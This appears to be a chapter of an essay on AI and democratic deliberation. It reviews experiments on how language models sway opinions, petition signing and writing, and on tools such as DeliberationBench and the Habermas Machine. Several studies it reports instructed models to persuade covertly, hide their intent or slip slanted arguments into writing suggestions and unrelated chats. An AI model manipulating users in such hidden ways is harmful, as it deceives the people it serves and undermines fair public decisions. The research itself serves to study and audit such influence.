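The outcome of a consultation depends on who takes part as well as on what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could get people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as asylum seekers' right to work and pig welfare. The participants were 14,779 British adults, and signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate page. The models were told to argue for the petition without revealing that they were trying to persuade.

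In the first experiment, conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. In the second, they raised it by 19.7 points, although average support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause, while opinions changed mostly among people who didn't.

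The instruction to use facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the model combine facts with six other techniques, such as helping people plan when and how to act. Across models and instructions, the effect on opinions was not significantly correlated with the effect on signing, but the two experiments compared only 15 and 8 conditions, too few to rule out a moderate link.

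An assistant could therefore tilt a consultation without changing anyone's mind. If it encouraged supporters of the bypass to submit a statement but only answered opponents' questions, supporters' statements would make up a larger share of the record. Comparing opinions before and after the conversation would not reveal this, so the operator would also have to check whether supporters and opponents were equally likely to go on to vote or submit a statement.

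Models can persuade people to give up money as well as to sign petitions, which takes little effort. In the contest with human persuaders, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. When participants were given another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

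### Deliberative polls as a standard

A 10-point shift isn't wrong in itself, because residents may have learned something true and relevant from the assistant. But it is hard to distinguish this from steering without first deciding what residents ought to think about the bypass.

Stray evaluates an assistant's answers by a standard of equal approval. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) instead evaluates how the answers change opinions, using a standard taken from deliberative polls.

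A deliberative poll begins like an ordinary one, with a random sample of the public answering questions about policy. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree, and question experts with competing views. Finally, they answer the original questions again. The second set of answers is supposed to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the matter properly. James Fishkin, a political scientist, developed the method in the 1980s, and organisers have since used it more than 150 times in 50 countries, according to Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*

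DeliberationBench uses 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in all. Six of its 12 topics concern US policy, such as taxes and voting rules. The other six come from a poll called the Meta Community Forum and concern how chatbots should behave.

For the comparison, 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked with one of six models, and then rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed the topic, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. Unlike in the persuasion experiments, the models had no instructions to take a side. Their system prompt told them only not to reveal which model they were.

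Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the US policy questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, or about 9 and 13 points on a scale of 0 to 100. These averages count movement in either direction. If one resident goes from 4 to 5 and another from 6 to 5, the average change is 1 point, although average support hasn't moved. The averages also include changes that would have happened without the conversation. They are similar in size to the effect of a model told to persuade, but they don't measure the same thing. Hewitt and colleagues describe the influence of the models they studied as modest beside that of models told to persuade.

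The main test looked at the average shift on each proposal. Here is how it works with invented figures for four local proposals:

| Proposal | Shift in the deliberative poll | Shift after talking with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Build the bypass | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Build a footbridge | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Raise parking charges | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Add bike lanes | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The two columns have a correlation of about 0.94, so the proposals that gained most in the poll also tended to gain most after the conversations. The shifts after the conversations were mostly smaller, and one was in the opposite direction.

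In the real data, the correlation was positive and statistically significant for both the US policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). There was no significant correlation in the control group, so chatting with a model doesn't by itself explain the result. Correlations this strong would rarely arise by chance, but that doesn't mean the model and the poll moved people by similar amounts. The six models had similar influence, although participants found some more accurate and enjoyable than others.

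Deliberative polls had cut the average gap between Democrats and Republicans on the US policy questions by 0.31 points, but conversations with models left it about the same. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could be the reason, but they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that people in a deliberative poll spend hours with others who disagree with them, whereas people talking to a model are on their own.

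### Does matching a poll make influence acceptable?

The reasoning behind DeliberationBench can be set out in five steps:

1. Some influence on opinions is good, so an assistant shouldn't aim to have none.
2. People disagree about which way opinion should move, but they can agree on a fair process for changing it.
3. Deliberative polls are such a process, because they change minds mainly through information, reflection and discussion.
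4. If a model shifts opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll on the same questions, this is some evidence that its influence is acceptable. If it shifts them in the opposite direction, this is a reason for concern.
5. The six models shifted opinions in broadly the same direction as the polls, so there is some evidence that their influence is acceptable.

Most people would agree that some influence is good. They may also find it easier to agree on a process than on an outcome, at least before they know which side the process will help.

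The claim that deliberative polls are fair is more open to challenge. Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can write the briefing materials and pick the experts without any bias. They also have to assume that a different random sample would have changed its views in much the same way. Poll results also go out of date, and Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

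The weakest step is inferring that a model's influence is acceptable because it shifts opinion in a similar way to a deliberative poll. Suppose a poll turned people against a bypass because they learned that it would cut the footpath to the school. A model might produce the same shift by inventing accident figures, and it would score just as well on the benchmark. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend also testing whether a model leaves people with true beliefs and represents different views fairly, which would make a good score considerably more meaningful.

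Another objection is that a model might inform people better than a poll does. For example, the poll's briefing might leave out a recent traffic study showing that the bypass would work, while the model mentions it. Support for the bypass might then rise after the conversations, although it fell in the poll. The benchmark would count this against the model, even though its users were better informed.

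Hewitt and colleagues agree that this would be a mistake. They expect such cases to be rare and suggest investigating each large difference, with particular suspicion if it benefits the company that made the model. They also advise against training models to match the polls. They think the benchmark should serve as a warning when the correlation is zero or negative, and they don't consider a perfect correlation the goal.

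This reply works if the benchmark is used only to flag possible problems. But investigators then have to decide whether the model or the poll informed people better, which requires them to judge the facts and arguments themselves. Using a poll was appealing because it seemed to avoid such judgements. It can still reduce their number, since investigators need to examine only the questions where the model and the poll disagree.

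A more practical problem for a town is that a model can score well overall and still steer people on a single question. One unusual shift among 65 proposals would hardly change the correlation, and shifting support for every proposal by the same amount would not change it at all. If the model in the invented example had added half a point of support to all four proposals, the correlation would still be 0.94. The published results also describe models with almost no system prompt, while a town's assistant would have its operator's instructions. The town would have to test the finished assistant on the bypass question, with a control group, and few towns will have a deliberative poll on their bypass to compare the result with.

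## Influence that users do not notice, and whether warnings help

An assistant that helps people write can influence them less noticeably than a persuasive model they talk with, because its arguments appear as the next words of their own sentences. In a conversation, people can read the model's arguments and answer them.

### Suggestions that appear while people write

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) first showed this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation in grey text about a second and a half after they stopped typing. These writers could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key, ask for another or ignore it. The software also added a hidden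 instruction to their text before sending it to the model. For half of them, the instruction was to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other half, why it is bad.

Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished fastest. But people who spent four to six minutes on the five-sentence task still leaned clearly towards their assistant's side.

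Their opinions also shifted, by 0.22 standard deviations (SD) with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

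*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to more contested issues in two experiments with 2,582 participants. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help, and another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing but received no suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

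On a five-point scale, people who had seen the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole shift.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier to measure how much each person's views changed. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. When one writer typed "In my view," the assistant completed the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The opinions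 of people who received suggestions again shifted towards the assistant's position, while the control group's opinions did not change.

About three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking.

A shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale equals about 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100. That is at least as large as the average effect of the British persuasion conversations, although the questions differed too much for a close comparison. The shift was about as large among people who accepted none of the suggested words, roughly 30% of those with the assistant in the first experiment. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagree with an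 assistant accept fewer of its suggestions. People who accepted nothing should therefore have ended up further from the assistant's position than the control group. They ended up closer, so reading the suggestions probably has some effect by itself.

Both papers measured opinions soon after the task, so the shifts may fade. They also share several authors, so independent replication is desirable. The researchers deliberately made the models strongly one-sided, and a model's ordinary slant may have much less effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), models that talked with people without instructions to steer them had no detectable persuasive effect. That result concerns conversation, not writing, but it suggests that a town should worry most about the instructions someone adds to its assistant.

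### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own opinion

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant. They then played each writer a recording of the session and asked what the writer had been thinking at each point.

People usually began with their own ideas, such as a memory or something they had read. When they paused to compose the next sentence, a suggestion appeared and they started reading it. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one of them said. "I'm reading the sentence." They then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which takes less effort than producing an argument. If they broadly agreed, or had no objection, they often kept it and adapted it to their own experience.

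Suppose a resident wants to write about the noise that a planned bypass would bring to the edge of town. The resident types "The bypass would" and pauses, and the assistant suggests "take heavy lorries away from the school". This is true and the resident agrees with it, so the comment becomes about lorries and the school. The resident has written nothing false or insincere, but the comment doesn't mention the noise.

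One of the 19 had a similar experience. This writer had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Checking whether each suggestion was true did not protect the writer, because the slant came from the choice of topics.

Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, sorting what people wrote and what the assistant suggested into 20 topics, such as mental health. People who saw suggestions on a topic were much more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text accepted directly from the assistant. A suggestion can put a subject in someone's mind even if they reject the wording, which may help explain why people who accept no suggestions can still shift their opinions.

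The writers still felt in control, because they could delete or change anything. Requarth (2026) argues in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that this feeling is misleading. Spotting a bad suggestion and noticing that one's whole view of a problem has shifted are different skills, and an expert who is good at the first may be no better than anyone else at the second.

None of this explains why a changed essay leads to a changed opinion. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 experiments, gave Dolan three possible explanations:

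- People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, because a mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance).
- They may work out what they think partly from what they see themselves writing (self-perception).
- Arguments for one side may simply be fresher in their memory when the survey asks for their opinion (biased scanning).

The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions fits biased scanning most easily, since the other two explanations depend on what people wrote. But suggestions can change what people write in their own words, so the other two remain possible. The explanation matters for a platform because a break before voting might reduce the effect if it comes mainly from fresh memory, but would probably do less if people had come to see the argument as their own.

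### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

An assistant can also slip its arguments into conversations about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with most of the features of the commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, once people were used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for a further eight weeks:

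- 1,422 people received a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary version.
- 632 people also kept the ordinary version, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

The hidden instruction was to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and then "weave in one or two sentences" for the model's side. The model was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no opening arose. The researchers chose basic income to give covert persuasion a good chance of working, since the topic is relevant to many everyday subjects and few Americans have firm views on it.

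| | Covert, eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

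The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. One reason is that many people in the covert group never saw the message. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of them. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60%.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. A sentence or two in a conversation about something else also seems to have only a weak effect on the people who receive it. The researchers estimated this effect by dividing the average shift, 0.034 SD, by 0.51, because being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. The result is about 0.07 SD, still only a fifth of the overt effect. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings also received more than twice as many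 persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no further.

Compared with users of the ordinary version, the covert group rated their chatbot as more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it about as much. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade people both effectively and secretly, because users would notice if the chatbot raised a subject more often or argued harder.

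The difference in perceived bias was about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, so it offers a town less protection than it may seem to. An operator could see it only by comparing a group's average with that of a control group. By the usual rules for planning experiments, each group would need about 1,100 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. A consultation with 300 participants therefore could not rely on a satisfaction survey to reveal a hidden instruction. Reading a sample of the assistant's replies would be a better check. As Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors can look for it there.

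### When the topic is already on the table

Before the main experiment, the same researchers ran a test on the platform that is more relevant to deliberation. They paid 4,423 people to discuss social media with the chatbot and randomly assigned each person to one of two versions. They instructed one version to give a balanced account of social media and mental health. They instructed the other to argue for the benefits of social media, search for favourable evidence, not volunteer any harms and never reveal its lean.

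That week, people with the slanted version were 0.168 SD more favourable to social media than those with the balanced version. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101 SD. By nine weeks it had fallen to about 0.03 SD and was no longer statistically significant.

The slanted version mainly made people less worried about harm from social media. It hardly changed their belief that social media helps them stay in touch with friends and family. They were also less likely to think that scientists consider social media harmful, and this belief was still about 0.1 SD weaker eight weeks later. Part of the difference may come from the balanced version, which told people about harms they might not have considered otherwise. The comparison is useful for platforms because the alternative to a slanted assistant is usually a fair one rather than none.

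Judging by the two designs, a deliberation platform is more like this test than like the eight-week experiment, though Velez and colleagues did not study deliberation. Covert persuasion about basic income was weak largely because the chatbot had to wait for a chance to raise the subject and could then say very little. A resident who asks a town's assistant about the bypass has already raised the subject. The assistant can discuss the bypass in every reply without seeming to change the subject, and it can slant them all by leaving things out.

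Suppose a town is evenly split and residents' opinions follow a bell curve. A shift of 0.034 SD would raise support from 50% to about 51%, and a shift of 0.168 SD would raise it to about 57%. The true figures would depend on how many people were close to the middle. In the eight-week experiment, the overt conversation moved support by 21 percentage points, compared with the 14 expected from a bell curve.

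Evidence from shopping points the same way. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 27% of people chose one. When it was instructed to promote them, 61% did. When it was also instructed to hide what it was doing, the share fell to 41%, and only 15% of people reported noticing any bias. Secrecy made the chatbot less persuasive, as Velez and colleagues would expect, but it was still more effective than just listing sponsored books first. Here too, the chatbot didn't have to wait for a chance to promote books, because everyone had come to choose one.

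The effect may be smaller in a real deliberation. Residents may know the road and hold firmer views on it than most people do on social media and mental health, and they also hear from neighbours who disagree. The social media test covered only one topic and was not preregistered, meaning that the researchers had not published their analysis plan beforehand. An assistant that tried to bring up the bypass in a consultation about library hours would also have few openings to do so, like the chatbot that argued about basic income.

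### Warnings that failed and warnings that worked

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards, that the assistant might be slanted. Neither warning reduced the shift. Accounts of the wording differ. Science News likens it to the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*) that they had warned people that the AI would be, or had been, biased, "and nothing helped".

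Salvi and colleagues told one group in advance that the chatbot would promote certain books, and labeled each of those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Telling people afterwards also had a limited effect. Before the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, between 30% and 39% of people in each group preferred keeping their book to receiving a dollar in cash. After they revealed this, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had promoted the sponsored books.

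People may also accept an influence that they know about. In research by Röttger and colleagues on writing assistance, writers objected to many of the ways a model's version misrepresented them, but they still preferred that version after learning of the distortions. Requarth describes a similar effect with flattery. In a 1997 experiment, Fogg and Nass told people that a computer's praise had nothing to do with their performance, but the praise still made them feel better about themselves and think more highly of the computer.

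*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) provides contrary evidence. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked with a model that tried to change their views, usually by arguing against their initial position. GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 discussed 15 issues, such as the death penalty, in the other. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

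The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 59%. In the second experiment, some people also learned exactly which side the model would argue for, but this made no significant difference. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

The figure of half may overstate the warning's practical benefit. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and then combined the percentages. When they combined the raw changes instead, the warning reduced movement by about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with the roughly 8 points that people moved without it. Both calculations show a real effect, but the second suggests that most of the persuasion remained.

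In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) varied what people were told about ChatGPT's politics. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, then tried to talk them out of it in three exchanges.

Some people first read an even-handed notice saying that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. This had practically no effect (0.017 SD). Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, which made the conversation 23% less persuasive. The reduction was 28% when the message also described political donations by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed him with a politician from that party.

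| Experiment | What people were doing | What they learned | Change in influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Writing with suggestions | The assistant is, or was, biased | No reduction |
| Salvi and colleagues | Choosing a book with a chatbot | It promotes some books, which carry labels | No significant reduction |
| Orchinik and Rand | Debating with a chatbot | Models can have instructions to persuade | 48% less |
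| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Debating with a chatbot | AI may be biased despite efforts to prevent it | No reduction |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Debating with a chatbot | It leans towards the other party | 23% to 28% less |

### What could explain the difference

The most plausible explanation is that a warning helps people when they have an opponent to argue with. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared the transcripts and found that people who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued back more, rather than losing interest or dismissing the chatbot. Someone writing with suggestions has nobody to argue with and only checks whether they agree with each suggestion. A true but one-sided suggestion passes that check with or without a warning.

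The experiments also differed in whose side the model took. In both debating experiments, it mostly argued against what people believed, so they had counterarguments ready. In the writing experiments, the slant depended on the topic and not on the writer, so many people received suggestions they already agreed with. Jakesch and colleagues found that such people rarely notice a slant. After a warning, they may look for something objectionable, find nothing and conclude that the assistant is fair.

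Wording matters as well. The warning that worked for Orchinik and Rand described a motive, namely that someone may have told the model to persuade. The even-handed notice that failed described an imperfection that developers were trying to fix, which is almost reassuring. If this is right, the notice that EU law requires will do little against slant, since it need only tell people that they are dealing with an AI. But wording can't explain everything, because by Naaman's account, the writers' views shifted even though they had been told plainly that their assistant was biased.

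Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings have to appear beside each suggestion, at the moment of influence. The labels in the book experiment appeared at that moment but made little difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea, since residents would probably object to a sponsored opinion, while shoppers may be happy with a sponsored book.

The second writing experiment could also easily have missed a small benefit from warnings by chance, because it divided 1,097 people among several groups. A reduction of 2 points out of 100, for example, is less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The experiment would have been less likely to miss the effect of a warning that removed half of the shift.

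None of these experiments tested the same warning on both people who were debating and people who were writing. That comparison would show whether the activity or the warning's wording matters more. A platform that offers both a chat window and help with drafting could run the test on its own participants.

### The cost of a warning

Warnings that work can also make people less likely to accept accurate information. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot presented the consensus of academic economists. Of the people who saw no message, 34% gave up their mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest message about bias. Those who read the strongest message also trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards and were less willing to have another such conversation.

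Warnings about bias could also lead people to doubt accurate answers. If accidents fell from 12 to 5 after a town closed its high street to cars, an honest assistant would give these figures to a resident who believes that accidents rose. A warning that the assistant may be promoting the council's position would give the resident a reason to dispute the correct answer. Opponents of the closure could produce the same effect by spreading the accusation themselves, whether or not it was true. Orchinik and Rand recognise this problem and call for warnings that make people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general, but they did not test how their warning affects conversations with an accurate model.

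An operator can reduce this drawback by replacing a general warning with specific information, such as the assistant's actual instructions and the documents it uses. Residents could then be wary of a slanted assistant without having to distrust a fair one. If the explanation above is correct, this would still do little for people who are writing. For them, writing before they see any suggestions may matter more than any notice. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the initial idea is his. A platform could enforce the same order by keeping suggestions off until a resident has finished a first draft.

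## Keeping the arguments and proposals written by people

Withholding suggestions until a resident has finished a first draft only delays the model's influence on the text. A stricter rule would stop the model from adding any content of its own to the debate. It could still sort contributions, link them, ask questions and point out gaps, but people would write every argument and proposal and cast every vote. For the bypass, the line might fall like this:

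| The model may | The model may not |
|---|---|
| Group the comments about lorries | Write a comment about lorries |
| Ask a resident who would lose from the bypass | Tell the resident who would lose |
| Point out that nobody has discussed the cost | Write an argument about the cost |
| Show which statements have support on both sides | Draft a compromise for people to vote on |
| Count the votes | Predict the votes of people who didn't cast one |

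Some developers of deliberation tools want people to do all the reasoning about the question itself. Their software would use models to show where a debate stands, flag poor patterns of reasoning and introduce participants who might make progress together. They worry that if a model produces the conclusions, people will skip the work that helps them understand the problem and each other.

The rule would take drafting help away from residents who find writing difficult. Operators would also have to decide whether translating a text or putting it into plain language counts as writing it.

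### YouCongress and its invented opinions

YouCongress, an open-source polling website, at first had a model write opinions for well-known people, under their names, to get the discussion going when a poll opened. These "digital twins" also voted. If a user didn't vote on a question, the site counted the majority view of the delegates that user had chosen. Suppose a user who hadn't voted had five delegates, of whom two supported a carbon tax and two opposed it. If the fifth was a digital twin, an opinion invented by a model decided which side the site counted the user on.

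The site dropped the digital twins in September 2025 and now relies on sourced quotations. A model still searches for the quotations, and people check them. Checking should catch fabricated quotations but is less likely to catch a one-sided choice of real ones. If a politician praised a bypass in 2015 and attacked it in 2025, both quotations are genuine, and the model's choice between them determines which way the politician's delegated votes go.

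### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine breaks the rule by design, since its purpose is to write statements that a group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, who knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. A group of about five people spent 15 minutes on each question:

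1. Each person privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The system wrote several group statements, and people rated and ranked them.
3. Each person privately criticised the winning statement.
4. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, and people ranked those.
5. People chose between the winning original and the winning revision.

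The system uses two language models. A generative model writes candidate statements, perhaps 32 of them, and a reward model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank them. The system then runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows people the winner or the top few. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the Schulze method as an example of the voting rule. This method compares statements in pairs, and a statement that beats each of the others wins.

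Suppose the reward model predicts these rankings for three statements about the bypass:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Build it | Build it with a footbridge | Don't build it |
| Ben | Build it | Build it with a footbridge | Don't build it |
| Cara | Build it with a footbridge | Build it | Don't build it |
| Dev | Don't build it | Build it with a footbridge | Build it |
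| Eve | Don't build it | Build it with a footbridge | Build it |

Only Cara puts the footbridge version first, but it beats each of the others by three votes to two. Suppose the model's prediction for Cara is wrong, and she would put "Build it" first and the footbridge version second. With the right prediction, "Build it" would have won both of its contests by three to two. This single error has changed the result, and people can't rank a statement that the simulated election has already eliminated.

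The 2026 paper reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. It also warns that the reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. One remedy it suggests is to show people the predictions made about them so they can correct mistakes.

### Its results

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to write statements for the others. People preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were trained and promised a bonus, but they weren't professionals and had no criticisms to work from. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

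People preferred the statement revised after the round of criticism in 64% to 68% of cases, and a further experiment showed that they weren't just favouring whatever came last. The criticism also gave dissenters more weight. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their weight, measured by how close the text was to each side's opinions, rose from 0.29 in the first statements to about 0.36 in the revised ones.

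Group members also moved closer to agreement. The researchers measured agreement as the larger side's share minus the smaller side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. This score rose by about 8 points on average, but it did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions.

Convergence of this kind could come from people understanding each other or from a slant in the statements. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, different groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion tended to move the same way across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups whose statements leaned further to one side also moved further to that side, and found no significant link. This is only moderately reassuring, because the check compares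 groups with one another and would probably miss a lean shared by all the groups' statements.

### The objection to optimising for agreement

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built the system to bring people together and then took convergence as proof that it had worked. People have long disagreed about whether democracy should aim at consensus, and the designers settled that question before anyone took part. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that participants never meet. They give opinions and rate statements alone, and the machine does everything in between. A language model also drafted the questions, and the researchers removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator can produce.

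In the bypass case, a statement that everyone wants safe routes and less traffic might win nearly unanimous approval without mentioning the hamlet's footpath to the school. Claude wrote similarly bland statements in the Polis pilot. Tessler and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that optimising for endorsement in very large groups could produce statements like these.

Tessler and colleagues defend the machine by pointing out that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without agreeing with all of it. The extra weight given to dissenters supports this defence. But the agreement score can rise either because a group has resolved its dispute or because it has stopped mentioning it, so an operator would also need to record which objections remain.

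A very small experiment suggests that looking for common ground can make a one-sided group more extreme. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues had 16 students discuss two Dutch climate policies in groups of four. In one session, a bot summed up the common ground and proposed compromises. In the other, a bot argued on behalf of a type of person missing from the group, drawing on a survey of more than 12,000 people. With the common-ground bot, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. With the other bot, most groups became more moderate.

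Four groups are too few to establish much, and the researchers call the results descriptive. But the Habermas Machine data show a milder version of the same pattern. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. If three out of four people oppose a policy, most of their common ground will be opposition to it.

Both bots in the Dutch experiment wrote their own text, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model can help without writing arguments.

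### Asking questions and pointing to gaps

The best evidence that it can comes from Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral, and it told people who asked for facts to look them up. Others answered similar questions in writing without a chatbot, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

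The researchers scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, which rates messages for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 SD above the control group and 0.27 SD above the people who had reflected in writing. About 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the typical control group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no effect. The benefit was larger (0.38 SD) in groups whose members disagreed at the start, while groups whose members were all on one side showed no clear benefit.

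Google's Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased towards a style that the chatbot encouraged. The researchers compared Gemma's scores with those of another Google model and with human readings of 108 messages, and found Gemma's scores reliable.

The chatbot doesn't seem to have steered people. During the reflection, 30% of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of the control group. But the control group changed their ratings more in the discussion that followed, and by the end the average change was almost the same (0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale). The direction of change did not differ either. The chatbot apparently brought forward a change that would have happened anyway. However, this chatbot had neutral instructions, and an operator could easily write questions that lead people toward one view.

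ArgumentBot posts arguments in the discussion, but people wrote them all in advance. In *LLM-based bot broadens the range of arguments in online discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) asked 66 experts about the use of AI in healthcare and turned their answers into a list of arguments with short explanations. Groups of four or five then discussed the subject for ten minutes. At three points, a model identified which arguments on the list had not come up, and the bot posted a randomly chosen one as a question beginning "Have you considered".

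| Experiment | Participants | Different arguments per group, no bot | With the bot as moderator | With the bot as AI moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,786 | 14.7 | 16.2 | not tested |
| Second | 2,611 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 16.6 |

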